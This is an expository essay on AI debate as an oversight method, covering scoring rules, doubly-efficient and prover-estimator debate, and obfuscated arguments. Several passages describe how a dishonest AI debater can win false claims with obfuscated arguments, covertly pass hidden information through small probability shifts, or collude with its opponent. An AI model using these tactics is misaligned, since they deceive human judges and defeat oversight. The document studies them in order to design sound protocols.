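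His alternative scores each turn. A debater gains 1 point for a rebuttal that convinces the judge, and the debater it rebuts loses 2. Conceding scores 0. In his example, two AIs advise someone who has found $100. The first suggests buying a kitten. The second objects that the owner may have to move to a building that bans pets, and recommends bringing donuts to work. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the colleagues are too health-conscious for donuts, and the second concedes. Each has gained 1 point and lost 2, so both finish on −1.

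The 2-point penalty is meant to make lying lose points on average. Let p be the chance that the debate ends after a given turn. A convincing lie gains 1 point, but if the debate continues, an honest opponent rebuts it and the liar takes the penalty. With a 1-point penalty, the expected gain is 1 − (1 − p) = p, so lying always gains points on average. With a 2-point penalty, it is 1 − 2(1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is negative when the debate is more likely to continue than to end.

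Kovařík had argued the opposite in *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate*, where he calls the zero-sum assumption critical. Demski quotes his example of a debater who spots a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out raises the debater's chance of winning by 5% but has a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater points out the flaw if confusing the judge leads to a draw, but keeps quiet if it makes both debaters lose.

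Shah replied in the comments on Demski's essay that a debater may keep arguing without winning. If arguments run out before the debate ends, the honest side gets the last word and honesty is the only equilibrium. If they never run out, every statement has a convincing rebuttal, nothing in the game distinguishes honest statements from dishonest ones, and no scoring rule can make honesty the only equilibrium. Demski's own rule is also flawed, because the first debater can open with a lie and the second may concede rather than risk losing 2 points. Demski agreed that this was bad. An honest rebuttal is worth making only if the chance of a convincing but dishonest reply is below one half, which he called a high bar. He later added to the essay that he had not given much of an argument for abandoning zero-sum scoring.

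Shah and Demski nearly agreed on the effect of letting debaters choose their own answers. Shah noted that a debater is tempted to keep fighting when the opponent has already taken the honest answer, and he expected both debaters to be honest if they answer simultaneously. Demski accepted that honesty could then be an equilibrium, but thought it might be a weak one, because if the last word decides the debate, a liar can also expect to draw on average and has no particular reason to tell the truth.

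Demski also gives a practical reason not to require one debater to lie. Suppose researchers had a tool that could detect when a neural network was working out how to deceive them. They could penalise such reasoning in training if both debaters were free to be honest. In a game where one debater is supposed to lie, the same penalty might keep training from making any progress.

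## Doubly-efficient debate: an affordable honest strategy for each side

The theorems described so far allow the debaters unlimited computing power. A real AI system has limited computing power, so a debater defending the true answer loses if finding its winning argument takes more than it has. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced doubly-efficient debate, a model that limits how much work an honest debater needs to do. The model always assigns debater A to claim that the answer is yes and debater B to dispute it.

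### What the definition requires

A protocol in this model consists of a strategy for A, a strategy for B and a rule for the judge. Both strategies must run in polynomial time. The judge's running time may grow only linearly with the length of the question and of a query to the oracle, a black box that represents human judgement. Ideally, the judge makes a constant number of queries, however hard the problem is.

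As before, completeness and soundness require each strategy to win more often than not when its side is true, whatever the opponent does. The time limit applies only to these two prescribed strategies, so the opponent can use unlimited computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as a formal version of the hope that telling the truth is easier than lying.

Doubly-efficient debate requires that whichever side is true can be defended with little computation. A protocol fails this requirement if a true "no" takes little computation to defend but a true "yes" takes an exponential search. Nobody chooses a side and, as in the PSPACE theorem, the guarantee does not restrict what a debater with the false side says.

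Assigned sides also affect how people use the system after training. In the 2018 game, a user could take the debater's stated answer without running a debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would keep running the debate, but without human judges. The user trusts A's output unless B points out a flaw.

### Finding one wrong step

The halving method from the PSPACE theorem already meets most of these demands if the computation is short enough to run. An honest A runs it once and reports the true midpoints. An honest B reruns the stretch in dispute, which halves every round, so B's total work is also close to that of one run. But the judge has to read a snapshot of the program's whole memory in every round, and that snapshot is large if the program is working on a long document.

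Cross-examination removes this overhead. The judge no longer has to read the whole debate, and everyone may question fresh copies of the debaters that cannot communicate with one another. With a language model, a fresh copy is the same model without the earlier messages. In Theorem 5.3, A writes out the entire computation, B names one step it claims is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The circuit protocol in the PSPACE section works the same way, except that here a step may be a question for a person.

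Suppose the question is whether more than half of 500 customer reviews complain about late delivery. The program asks the oracle whether each review complains, keeps a running total and compares the final total with 250. If 240 reviews complain, the answer is no, but A has to argue for yes. If A misreports a review, B names that review and a person reads it. If A adds wrongly, the judge checks the sum without asking anyone. If A writes the true total of 240 and then "yes", B points to the last step. If 260 reviews complain instead, A can write the truth throughout, and every step B could name is correct.

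B runs the program and looks for the first entry where A's record differs from its own. A later differing entry may not expose the error. If A misreports review 17, every total after it is too high, but each one follows correctly from the total before. A judge who checked the total after review 300 would find nothing wrong, and B would lose.

If the program takes T steps, each honest debater does work on the order of T log T, about as much as running the program once. The judge makes a constant number of oracle queries and does work on the order of l log T, where l is the length of a query. The log T factor is there because the judge has to read the positions of the entries it checks. The honest side always wins. In the example, a person reads at most one review instead of 500.

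The 2023 rules do not state that A's record must end in "yes". Without that requirement, A could write an accurate record ending in "no", and B would have no error to name. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2026 circuit protocol closes this gap with its rule about the final gate.

Fixing the sides hardly matters for a computation like this one, because running the program reveals the answer and an accurate record can support "no" just as well as "yes". The protocol could let A announce whichever answer it found and then write the same record, with no extra computation.

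### When human answers vary

People disagree, and the same person may answer a question differently on another day. Theorem 6.2 therefore allows an oracle that draws a fresh random answer to each query, so the program no longer has a single correct record. It outputs "yes" with probability above 2/3 if the true answer is yes, and below 1/3 if the true answer is no.

Many small errors in the answer probabilities can now add up to a wrong verdict, even though each is too small for the judge to notice. To rule this out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues limit the theorem to K-Lipschitz programs. In such a program, if no answer probability changes by more than δ, the probability of the final output changes by less than Kδ, so a small K limits the effect of these errors.

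For example, suppose a program asks 100 questions and outputs "yes" only if all 100 answers are yes. If each answer is yes with probability 0.999, the program outputs "yes" about 90% of the time. If each answer is yes with probability 0.99, it does so only 37% of the time. Changing the probability of each answer by 0.009 changes the probability of the output by about 0.54, so K is at least about 60. If the program instead takes the majority of 100 answers, each of which is yes with probability 0.9, K is only about 2.

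The debate goes through the program one entry at a time. For each entry, A states the probability that it is a 1. In the review of research on caffeine and learning, A might put the probability that a person would find a clear flaw in a certain study at 3/4. The debaters then draw the entry together. Each supplies a random number between 0 and 1, and they add the two and drop the whole-number part of the sum. The entry is 1 if the result is at most 3/4. If A supplies 0.7 and B supplies 0.6, the result is 0.3 and the entry is 1.

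Each number comes from a fresh copy that cannot see the other number, so one honest debater is enough to make the result random. This fixes the weakness of the halving method, which let a dishonest Alice pick a run of convenient outcomes when a simulation had random steps.

B may stop the debate at any entry by disputing A's probability. The judge then asks many people that one question and compares the share who say yes with A's number. B wins if the two differ by more than the judge's tolerance, and A wins otherwise. If B never objects, the last entry decides the debate. An honest B estimates each probability from its own predictions of human judgement. It objects only if, by its estimate, A's number is off by at least twice the tolerance, so it rarely loses a dispute it starts.

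The number of human answers the judge needs grows with K² but not with the length of the program, so the judge saves work only if K is well below the square root of T. Even when K = 1, the published protocol sets the judge's tolerance at 1/600, and measuring a probability that precisely takes about 20 million human answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues verified the theorem with Lean, a program that checks proofs, using somewhat different constants. The debaters have to predict human judgement even more precisely than the judge measures it, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that this may assume too much ability in AI systems.

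With completeness 3/5 and soundness 2/5, a debater assigned the false side can win up to two in five debates, whichever side that is. Most of this is due to the program's randomness. When the answer is no, the program itself may output "yes" in almost a third of runs, so A can win even while reporting every probability accurately. Cheating raises the limit only from 1/3 to 2/5. One win is therefore weak evidence of which side is true, but the majority verdict of 101 debates is right about 98% of the time. In training, a debater on the false side still gets some reward, though less than an honest debater gets on the true side.

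The judge's tolerance also leaves an honest-looking A some freedom. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show how a debater could use it to pass on information unrelated to the question. In their model, A shifts its probabilities slightly depending on a hidden yes-or-no fact. Each entry reveals very little, but the total information revealed can grow in proportion to the number of entries, and A remains about as likely to win. They suggest that B also look for small discrepancies that persist over several rounds, which limits how much A can pass on but makes more work for the judge.

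### A witness for one side only

All of this requires a program that works out the answer, and for many questions nobody has one, although people could check a proposed solution. In their 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore extend the model to problems where the answer is yes exactly when a witness exists that a program can check with the oracle's help. They call such problems arguably the most important for safety, because these include the case where an AI system proposes a plan and argues that it will work. They use the same kind of problem in their 2025 paper on prover-estimator debate.

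The protocol adds an opening move in which A provides a witness, and the debaters then argue about the program that checks it. The honest side is still guaranteed to win when the oracle's answers are fixed (Theorem 7.1), and the figures of 3/5 and 2/5 still hold when they are random (Theorem 7.2). In the caffeine example, A now writes the plan for the review instead of the researcher, and justifies each part of it. The plan and its justification together are the witness. The program checks the justification and carries out the plan, and B may object to any step of either.

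Both theorems give A an efficient strategy only if A already has a witness. They do not cover how A finds the witness, which may be the hardest part of the problem. B does not need a witness because it only has to check what A provides.

In the wedding example, suppose each of the ten tables seats ten guests and only the host can say who would quarrel with whom. A proposes a seating plan and predicts the host's answer for all 450 pairs of guests who share a table, 45 pairs per table. If the plan has a fault, B searches the pairs, finds one that would quarrel and names it, and the host answers only for that pair. But there are more than 10⁸⁵ ways to divide the guests among the tables, and A may not have found a good one.

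| True answer | What A has | Winner, if B checks properly | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | A working plan | A | Yes, correctly |
| Yes | No working plan, although one exists | B | No, wrongly |
| No | No working plan, because none exists | B | No, correctly |

In the middle row, A has the true side but cannot defend it. Any plan it offers puts two enemies together, and B points them out. This does not contradict the theorems, because completeness assumes A has a witness, and soundness applies only when the answer is no.

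The judge cannot tell the last two rows apart. B wins because A's plan failed. B never gives evidence that a good plan is impossible, and it may not know whether one exists. In the debate about customer reviews, by contrast, a full record ending in "no" would have been positive evidence for "no".

Letting A choose its side would not help. If A said "no", B would have to argue for "yes" and produce a plan, and if B could not find one either, "no" would win again. An A that wants to win would therefore say "no" whenever it expects that neither debater can find a plan, whether or not one exists. Letting A choose can lead to the true answer only if a debater can find the witness or if the problem also has checkable evidence for "no".

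If a witness exists but neither debater can find it, the wording of the question determines which mistake the judge makes. If the question is "Is there a plan that meets these safety rules?", the judge passes over a good plan. If it is "Does this software have a security hole?", the witness is a working attack, and the judge clears faulty software.

### An argument that a person could check

The honest debater's strategy is feasible to compute because these theorems cover fewer problems than the 2018 theorem. A person must be able, in principle, to check the whole argument, and A must be able to write it out in full. The judge reads only a small part, but the rest has to exist so that B can search it. In the 2018 model, debaters with unlimited compute could argue about a computation with 2¹⁰⁰ steps that nobody could write down. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also expect that very powerful AI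 systems may quickly do things for which no human-checkable record exists.

The requirement is hard to meet when an argument branches. Suppose a claim rests on 99 subclaims, each of those on another 99, and so on for five levels. The bottom level then has about 9.5 billion claims. Li and colleagues observe that doubly-efficient debate would still cut the judge's queries to one, but the debaters would have to work through the whole tree, which is infeasible in most cases. Debaters who follow only one branch avoid that work but may run into obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can efficiently find.

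Human judgement is also the standard of truth in the theorems. The true side is the one the program would reach if people answered all its queries. If most people make the same mistake about a query, the honest strategy is to repeat it, because B would win by objecting to any other answer. Modelling people's answers as random accounts for disagreement between them but not for errors they share. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can still verify computations when the oracle is wrong about some of the queries.

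### Proofs without an opponent

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate depends on unrealistic assumptions: that the two AI systems have equal abilities and the right incentives to argue against each other, and that one of them is truthful.

The demand for equal abilities does not quite fit doubly-efficient debate, since the honest side can beat an opponent with unlimited computing power as long as it can run the program and predict human judgement. The point about truthfulness is stronger, because assigning opposite sides ensures that one debater has the true side, but not that it plays the honest strategy. If A puts one false entry in its record and B misses it, or has learned to cooperate with A and stays quiet, the judge accepts a false answer.

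Chen and colleagues therefore study protocols with a single prover, which argues that the answer is yes while the judge does all the checking. They cite a 2025 proof by Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan that no such protocol can work efficiently for every computation that queries an oracle.

One example of the difficulty is a program that asks 1,000 unpredictable questions and outputs "yes" if an odd number of the answers are yes. A single false answer reverses the output. A judge who checks ten answers at random has a 1% chance of finding it, and can be sure of finding it only by checking all 1,000. In a debate, B would point to the false answer. A single-prover protocol has no B, so it needs some extra condition on either the program or the oracle.

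One such condition is that the program is robust, meaning that its output stays the same even if a small fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. To produce a false output, a prover then has to falsify more than that fraction, so spot checks are likely to catch it. In one protocol, the prover records every query and answer and sends the judge a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list, so that it cannot alter an entry later. It then gives a compact cryptographic proof that the program outputs "yes" with those answers. The judge picks 2/ε entries at random and checks their answers against the oracle.

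If ε is 1%, the judge checks 200 entries, whether the program makes ten thousand queries or a billion. A prover that has falsified more than 1% of the answers has less than a 14% chance of passing all 200 checks, and repeating the protocol lowers that chance. The cryptography protects only against cheating provers with limited computing power. Chen and colleagues also give a version that works against provers with unlimited computing power, but it requires more queries from the judge if the program's later queries depend on the answers to earlier ones.

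Robustness is a strict condition because it has to hold for every input. Even the count of customer reviews fails it, since one changed answer reverses the result if exactly 251 of the 500 reviews complain. Chen and colleagues suggest that many tasks could be made robust by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer, but they leave making this precise to future work. Repetition protects against random mistakes better than against a prover that picks which answers to falsify. If eleven people answer each of the 1,000 questions in the odd-or-even program, the prover may have to falsify six answers instead of one, but six out of 11,000 is a smaller fraction than one out of 1,000.

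A debate with two debaters still needs a condition like this when the argument is too large to write out. Li and colleagues point out that, for a single step of an argument, this kind of robustness is a special case of the limit on sensitivity in their two-debater protocol. In their protocol, Bob can also check the most important subclaims with higher probability, whereas the single-prover judge samples all entries equally.

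Under the other condition in Chen and colleagues, the program does not have to be robust, but the oracle's answers must follow a polynomial of low degree, a formula built from limited powers of its inputs. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so a single false answer in the prover's list produces disagreement almost everywhere. The prover commits to one polynomial that encodes its queries and another that encodes the answers. The judge picks a random point and makes one query to check whether the two match there.

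This works for a database, because a standard construction extends its entries to a polynomial. It is hard to see how it could work for human judgement, because the random point usually does not correspond to any real question that a person could be asked. Chen and colleagues present the protocol only as a first step toward oracles that a simple machine learning model could learn. Li and colleagues think it implausible that the methods of classical interactive proofs will carry over to human judgement, because those methods rely on the inner workings of the black box, and applying them would in effect require reading the code that implements human judgement.

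With no opponent, the prover can argue for whichever output it found. It proves "yes" either for the program or for a copy with its output reversed. The judge learns nothing from a failed proof about which output is right. The judge also needs a description of the program beforehand, and Chen and colleagues leave open how to verify tasks that nobody knows how to do.

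## Obfuscated arguments: knowing the true side without being able to defend it

In the wedding example, A defended the true side and lost because it had no seating plan to offer. A debater that is sure of the true answer can also lose if its opponent presents a long argument containing a mistake that neither of them can find. Researchers call such an argument an obfuscated argument.

### A debate about two pipes

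Barnes and colleagues ran into the problem in their 2019 debates between people. Barnes was playing both sides of a physics debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was confident that without friction or other energy loss the water must squirt equally far from both, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side also had a plausible argument. By Bernoulli's principle, the pressure in a fluid is lower where it flows faster. This suggested that the pressure was higher in one pipe, which would make its water squirt further.

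The honest debater could say that this conclusion was wrong and give an independent reason, but she couldn't identify the faulty step in the Bernoulli argument. Under the rules at the time, the judge had to accept an argument if the opponent couldn't point out a flaw in it, so knowing there was a flaw somewhere didn't help her.

The judge might have found the perpetual motion argument simpler and more convincing. Barnes and colleagues did not want to depend on that, because the judge would then have to weigh two large arguments in an unfamiliar field, which debate is supposed to avoid by narrowing the dispute to one small claim.

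In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that they could apparently construct such arguments for every physics question they had been studying. They published examples about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. Each is a tree of claims, with lower claims supporting higher ones. At the early branches it is unclear which half of the tree contains the mistake, and they saw no easy way to find it except to check every claim. Irving and others had already pointed out that the best play might be too hard for real debaters to compute. Barnes and Christiano added that a dishonest debater could often create this difficulty in ordinary language, without cryptography.

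The evidence for this is fairly thin. In a 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Barnes said that her team had not robustly shown it by experiment. They had written some of these arguments, looked them over and concluded that a practised debater could probably produce them at will. A commenter on the 2020 post asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, and was told that nobody had tested this systematically. Brown-Cohen and colleagues later took the work as a sign that debaters are likely to drift toward obfuscation in some settings, which is plausible but a stronger claim than Barnes made.

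### What makes an argument obfuscated

In Barnes and Christiano's definition, both debaters know that the conclusion of an obfuscated argument is wrong. A few flawed steps make the argument invalid, but the argument is so large that a simple search is unlikely to find one. Neither debater knows where the flaws are, so the honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

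This is harmful mainly because the judge cannot tell such arguments from some sound ones, which are also long and depend on so many steps that a few errors would ruin them. A dishonest critic can claim that a sound argument contains an error it cannot locate. The judge then hears the same disagreement as when the argument is obfuscated, with one debater saying the argument can be trusted and the other saying it can't. Checking a step is unlikely to settle the matter, because every step of the sound argument is correct and so are almost all steps of the obfuscated one.

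An honest debater with a sound argument could escape the problem by convincing the judge that the critic would have found a flaw if there were one. Barnes and Christiano add the condition that the debater can't do this, because the claim about the critic is false, because the debater doesn't know whether it is true, or because the debater knows it only from experience that it can't put into an argument.

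They also considered whether other features distinguish an obfuscated argument from an honest one. An obfuscated argument usually differs from the reasoning that led the debater to its belief, but an honest debater may also have to replace a private shortcut with a longer argument that the judge can follow. Length isn't a reliable sign either, because honest arguments can also be long. They drew up two partial trees for honest arguments about physics, and each already had around 30 claims with less than half of the tree filled in. At the ends of the branches, the two debaters' probabilities differed by at most about four percentage points (roughly 100% against 96%), and the judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure of a claim to favour the honest side.

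The commenter who asked about other experts also suggested that the honest debater could start a debate about whether the argument looks suspicious. The reply was that this is the obvious next step, but the reasons for suspicion may be hard to defend. For example, someone who has solved many physics problems may feel that one approach will get messy and another won't, but be unable to prove it to a layperson.

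A debater can use logic to hide a mistake. To argue for a false claim F, the debater picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, then asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Since F is false, exactly one of these assertions is false, and nobody can tell which without knowing whether A is true. The debater can defend each assertion the same way, using a new uncertain statement each time. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, and exactly one is false. In the looser, ordinary-language version, the debater looks for subclaims that would probably be true if its answer were right and have about an even chance of being true if it is wrong.

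The earlier debate about counting primes can go wrong in a similar way. Bob could beat a false total because he knew the true count for every range. Barnes and colleagues consider debaters who know the overall total but can count only short ranges exactly and have to estimate longer ones. Suppose Alice adds 8 to the total and splits the excess evenly whenever she divides a range. Her counts soon differ from Bob's estimates by less than the estimates' margin of error, so he has to guess which half to challenge. Twenty rounds of halving produce about a million short ranges with about 8 errors spread among them, so his chance of ending at a false count is about 1 in 130,000.

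### A composite number defended as prime

Barnes and Christiano's simplest example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test can show that a number this large has factors without finding them. If p is an odd prime, 2^(p−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves a remainder of 64, which shows that 91 is not prime but doesn't reveal its factors, 7 and 13. Some composite numbers pass this check, so in practice people use a stricter version called the Miller-Rabin test, which is fast even for numbers with hundreds of digits. Both debaters can run it and be certain that RSA-2048 is composite.

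Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe how debater A can still argue that such a number is prime. A divides the range of possible factors up to the number's square root into q intervals and claims that none contains a factor. The range can stop at the square root because at least one of two factors is always that small. Debater B picks an interval to dispute, A divides it into q smaller ones, and they repeat this for d levels until the judge can check what is left. Exactly one of the q^d final intervals contains a factor, so if B picks at random, it finds the factor with probability 1/q^d.

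For example, 999,962,000,357 is 999,979 × 999,983. Its square root is just under a million, so six levels with ten intervals each are enough. Each level settles one more digit of the factor B is looking for, and B has to pick 9, 9, 9, 9, 7 and 9 in turn. If B guesses, its chance is one in a million. A computer could try every candidate, so in practice B would win this debate. The square root of RSA-2048 has 309 digits, so the debate needs 309 levels of ten intervals, and B's chance of guessing the factor is 1 in 10³⁰⁹. Ruling out even numbers and other obvious non-factors hardly improves that chance.

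A cleverer strategy for choosing intervals won't help B either. If B could reliably pick the right interval at every level, its choices would give the factor one digit at a time, so winning this debate is as hard as factoring the number.

B can still make accurate statements about A's argument. If A divides the range into two parts, B can say that the claim about each part has about an even chance of being true, but that the two claims cannot both be true. The 2020 rules let debaters state such conditional probabilities. However, A can likewise claim that some step in B's proof that the number is composite must be wrong, without knowing which step.

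Those rules also deduct a small part of a debater's score for choosing where the debate goes next. As Barnes explained to Filan, a debater who knows where the mistake is can accept this, because it recovers the lost points when it reaches the mistake and wins. B knows that there is a mistake but not where it is, so it would lose points at every level and almost never recover them.

Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would defeat debate in practice. A proof that the primality test works is short, and finding an error in a short proof is much easier than factoring a huge number. The judge could therefore treat the critic's failure to find an error as evidence that the proof is sound, and reject arguments that depend on nobody finding a factor. They expect more trouble in subjects such as physics, where the judge has no comparable sense of how hard each flaw would be to find.

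### Which side it pays to choose

Neither Barnes and Christiano nor the commenters on their post treat obfuscation as a problem about choosing sides. In the team's experiments, one debater always defended the correct answer. The analysis below, which is not in their work, applies their examples to the game in which Alice chooses an answer and Bob opposes it.

In that game, Alice told the truth because Bob would beat any false answer. Suppose she now has to say whether RSA-2048 is prime. If she says "composite", she can choose a very short argument. She names a base for which RSA-2048 fails the Miller-Rabin test, and the judge repeats the calculation, which takes a few thousand multiplications. Bob can attack only the short proof that the test is valid. If she says "prime", she can present the argument about intervals, and Bob has to answer it.

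The honest debater knows the same facts in both cases, but it can use them only when it speaks first. Completeness holds because an honest Alice always wins, but soundness fails because a dishonest Alice also wins unless Bob guesses a 309-digit factor. Telling the truth slightly improves Alice's chance of winning, but no training process could detect a difference of 1 in 10³⁰⁹.

Bob would do better if he could respond with the Miller-Rabin calculation instead of picking an interval. The 2019 rules would allow this, since they let both debaters present their own arguments. But the rules did not settle which disputed claim the debate should pursue, and as a precaution the experimenters let the dishonest debater decide. Alice would then choose to pursue her intervals, and the debate would never get to Bob's proof.

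RSA-2048 is a favourable case because the true answer has a short argument. Other true answers have only long arguments, or none that a judge could follow. Barnes and Christiano think that experts can justifiably be 90% sure of far more things than they could prove to a layperson in a reasonable time. The table shows how Alice fares under two simple rules for judging arguments that Bob cannot refute.

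| Alice's answer and argument | Every unrefuted argument wins | Large unrefuted arguments lose |
|---|---|---|
| True, with a short argument | Wins | Wins |
| True, with a large but sound argument | Wins | Loses |
| True, with no argument the judge can follow | Loses | Loses |
| False, with an obfuscated argument | Almost always wins | Loses |

If every unrefuted argument wins, Alice does better by giving a false answer when she knows the truth only from experience. For example, she might correctly recognize that a bridge design is unsafe because it resembles many failed designs, but be unable to explain this to the judge. She might still be able to write a thousand-step argument that the design is safe, with one mistake that nobody can find, and the rule would reward her for it. If the true answer also has an argument, both answers earn about the same reward, so Alice may as well choose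 whichever is easier to argue for.

Having both debaters choose at the same time does not restore the incentive to give the true answer. In the earlier version of that game, a debater gained a point by giving the true answer, whatever the other said. Barnes and colleagues feared that a dishonest debater could force a draw with an overly long argument. If every disagreement ends in a draw, all the scores in that game become zero, so two false answers are as stable as two true ones.

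If sides are assigned, Bob may have to argue that RSA-2048 is composite and lose, even though he knows he is right. Training would then penalise him for defending the truth. If he could choose his side, he could avoid the loss by also saying "prime", and the judge would hear both debaters give an answer they know is false.

The other rule, under which large unrefuted arguments lose, removes the reward for obfuscation. But it also makes Alice lose with a true answer if her only argument for it is large. She then has no reason to prefer the true answer to the false one, and a judge who sees her lose cannot tell which she gave. If the rules let her say that the question is too hard to settle, that becomes her best answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept a similar limitation in prover-estimator debate, which rejects some true arguments that are too sensitive to small errors because it cannot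 distinguish them from false ones.

Barnes and Christiano take a position between the two rules. They would trust a large argument only if challenging it at random would probably reveal any flaw it had. It would if the argument were small enough to search, or if it would remain valid unless it had many flaws. Chen and colleagues later required the same kind of robustness for proofs without an opponent.

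These two cases cover a much smaller range of arguments than researchers had hoped. The 2018 theorem covers PSPACE, and Barnes and colleagues had extended it to the larger class NEXP by adding cross-examination. Both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. For debaters limited to polynomial time, Barnes and Christiano think one can trust only conclusions in MA, the class in which a prover writes out a complete proof of polynomial length and a judge checks it efficiently using random choices. Writing out the whole argument, as in doubly-efficient debate, avoids obfuscation but stays within that limit. Barnes and Christiano believe many important decisions cannot be justified by arguments this small or this robust.

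### Testing the debater on related problems

When A claims that an interval contains no factor, it implies that it can tell whether one is there. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), a follow-up to the paper on doubly-efficient debate, proposes letting B test this ability. The test is meant to catch A claiming knowledge it doesn't have, even if B cannot find the mistake in A's argument.

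The post represents what the AI system knows by a second oracle, alongside the one for human judgement, which can answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know". Its answers may go beyond what people know, but each can in principle be broken down into a longer series of steps that people can check. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, and each would take another 1,000 to justify to a person. Writing everything out would take a million steps. If B could point to the one false step, A would have to expand only that one, and the debate would need about 2,000. Obfuscation prevents this because A can answer "no" at every step where its oracle would say "I don't know", and B then has to check all million steps to find the false one.

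Under the proposal, B may respond to such an argument by making up a similar problem whose answer it already knows. In the primality case, B multiplies two large primes and gives the product to a copy of A that has not seen the debate. If the copy claims that some interval contains no factor, B can move the debate to the new number. B knows that number's factors, so it can follow the intervals down to one of them and win. If A could find factors, its copy would answer correctly and B would gain nothing. If the copy says it doesn't know, B must return to the original argument and pick a step as before.

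For the test to work, B must be able to create problems of the relevant kind together with their hidden solutions, which the post calls trapdoors. A must also be unable to tell these problems from those in real debates. Otherwise, A could bluff in the debate and admit ignorance in the test.

For some problems, B cannot meet the first requirement. One example uses a cryptographic hash function, a procedure that scrambles its input so that nobody knows how to work backwards from the output. The problem is to find a string that, combined with a given string, produces a fixed output. Finding even one solution is hard, so B cannot make up an instance with a known solution. But if the output is part of the question, B can pick both strings, compute the output and then ask for one of the strings. Whether B can meet the requirement seems to depend on whether it can set part of the question after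 choosing the solution.

The post also describes a general way to create this freedom. B picks a possible solution at random and runs the program that checks solutions. B poses the original problem if the program accepts the pick, and the reversed problem if the program rejects it. A solution to the reversed problem is anything the original program rejects, so B knows a solution either way. But this works only if reversed problems are about as common in real debates as the originals, and they can be far harder. For example, it is easy to decide whether a network contains a route of at most a certain length between two points. The reversed problem is to decide whether there is a longer route that never visits a point twice, and nobody knows an efficient method for this in general. The assumption would therefore require debaters to handle problems that no feasible system can solve.

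A commenter raised a more basic objection, asking why the copy of A wouldn't simply say "I don't know". Even without having seen the debate, it would notice that it doesn't know the factors of the new number. The test would then be inconclusive, and B would have to guess again. The reply was that B would need some guarantee that the two problems are about equally hard. With that guarantee, repeated answers of "I don't know" on similar problems would be evidence that A could not have known the answers it gave in the debate. The team did not know how to state such a guarantee in a useful form, and said they could not make this protocol work.

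Another commenter hoped that obfuscation might be possible only in special circumstances that one could learn to recognise, since the debater has to spread a small chance of error over a great many claims. The reply distinguished the primality case from a milder and more common one. If the question asks for the best option, Alice may give the best answer she has found while knowing that a longer search would find a better one. Giving Bob more computing power than Alice will often expose this, and one can check whether the verdict changes when Alice has the advantage instead. With a large composite number, extra computing power barely helps Bob until he has enough to find a factor. The team hoped to show that such wide gaps occur only in problems with some additional structure that a protocol could exploit.

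## Prover-estimator debate: one debater picks an answer, the other gives probabilities

In prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues no longer require an honest debater to point to the flaw in an obfuscated argument. Instead, debater A, the prover, has to show where the probabilities given by debater B, the estimator, are wrong. If neither debater can find the flaw in A's argument, A cannot show where B's probabilities are wrong, and a false answer earns A almost nothing.

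The main theorem of the 2025 preprint contained an error in how it defined stability, the condition that small errors in the subclaims change the conclusion only a little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues published a corrected version in July 2026 that changes the definition of stability, the payments and the guarantees.

### How a debate runs

Suppose the question is whether a fertiliser raised wheat yields in more than half of 12 field trials. A trial counts as a success if yields rose on more than half of its 12 plots. Eight trials succeeded, with yields rising on eight plots in each. In each of the other four trials, yields rose on only four plots, so the true answer is yes. The judge can look up the harvest records for one plot but doesn't have time to look up all 144.

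The debate goes as follows.

1. A answers yes or no.
2. B gives a probability that the answer is yes.
3. A random generator that neither debater controls draws yes or no with B's probability. A receives a small opening reward if the draw matches its answer.
4. A says whether B's probability is too high, too low or about right. It then splits the question into subclaims, one for each trial.
5. B gives a probability for each subclaim, and the generator draws an outcome for each. The majority rule turns the 12 outcomes into a yes (1) or a no (0). If A said "too low", it receives this result minus B's earlier probability, multiplied by the scale for the round. If A said "too high", it receives the negative of that amount. If it said "about right", it receives nothing.
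6. A picks one trial, and the debaters repeat steps 4 and 5 with that trial and its 12 plots.
7. A picks one plot and bets on B's probability for it. The judge checks the plot, and the judge's finding takes the place of the random draws.

B loses whatever A gains. In step 5, A's average gain depends on the gap between B's earlier probability and the one implied by B's new numbers, which measures how inconsistent B's estimates are. Only the last step compares B's number with the judge's finding. The evidence for that check comes from a copy of A that has not seen the debate, so A can't tailor the evidence to how the debate went.

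The scale grows by a fixed factor ρ each round. If ρ is 4 and there are two rounds of splitting (d = 2), the opening reward is 1/64 and the scales are 1/16, 1/4 and 1.

### A flaw that neither debater can find

Suppose A defends a false answer with ten subclaims that must all be true for the answer to hold. One of them is false, and neither debater knows which. In the older recursive debates, B would have to pick the false one and would have a one-in-ten chance of being right. In prover-estimator debate, B can instead give the answer a probability of 0 and each subclaim a probability of 0.9.

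A must now pick a subclaim and bet on whether its estimated probability, 0.9, is too low or too high. The subclaim is true nine times out of ten. If A bets that 0.9 is too low, it gains 0.1 in those nine cases and loses 0.9 in the tenth, before scaling, so its average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. Betting that 0.9 is too high also gains nothing on average.

B's probabilities must be consistent with each other. If B gave each of the ten subclaims 0.9 independently, all ten draws would be true about 35% of the time. This would contradict the probability of 0 that B assigned to the answer, and A could gain by betting that 0 was too low. B can avoid this because the rules let it state its probabilities one at a time, after seeing the earlier draws. B says 0.9 for the first subclaim. If that is drawn true, B says 8/9 for the second, and so on down to 0 for the tenth if the first nine are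 all true. Once a draw is false, B says 1 for the rest. Every debate then has exactly one false subclaim, and each subclaim is the false one in one debate out of ten.

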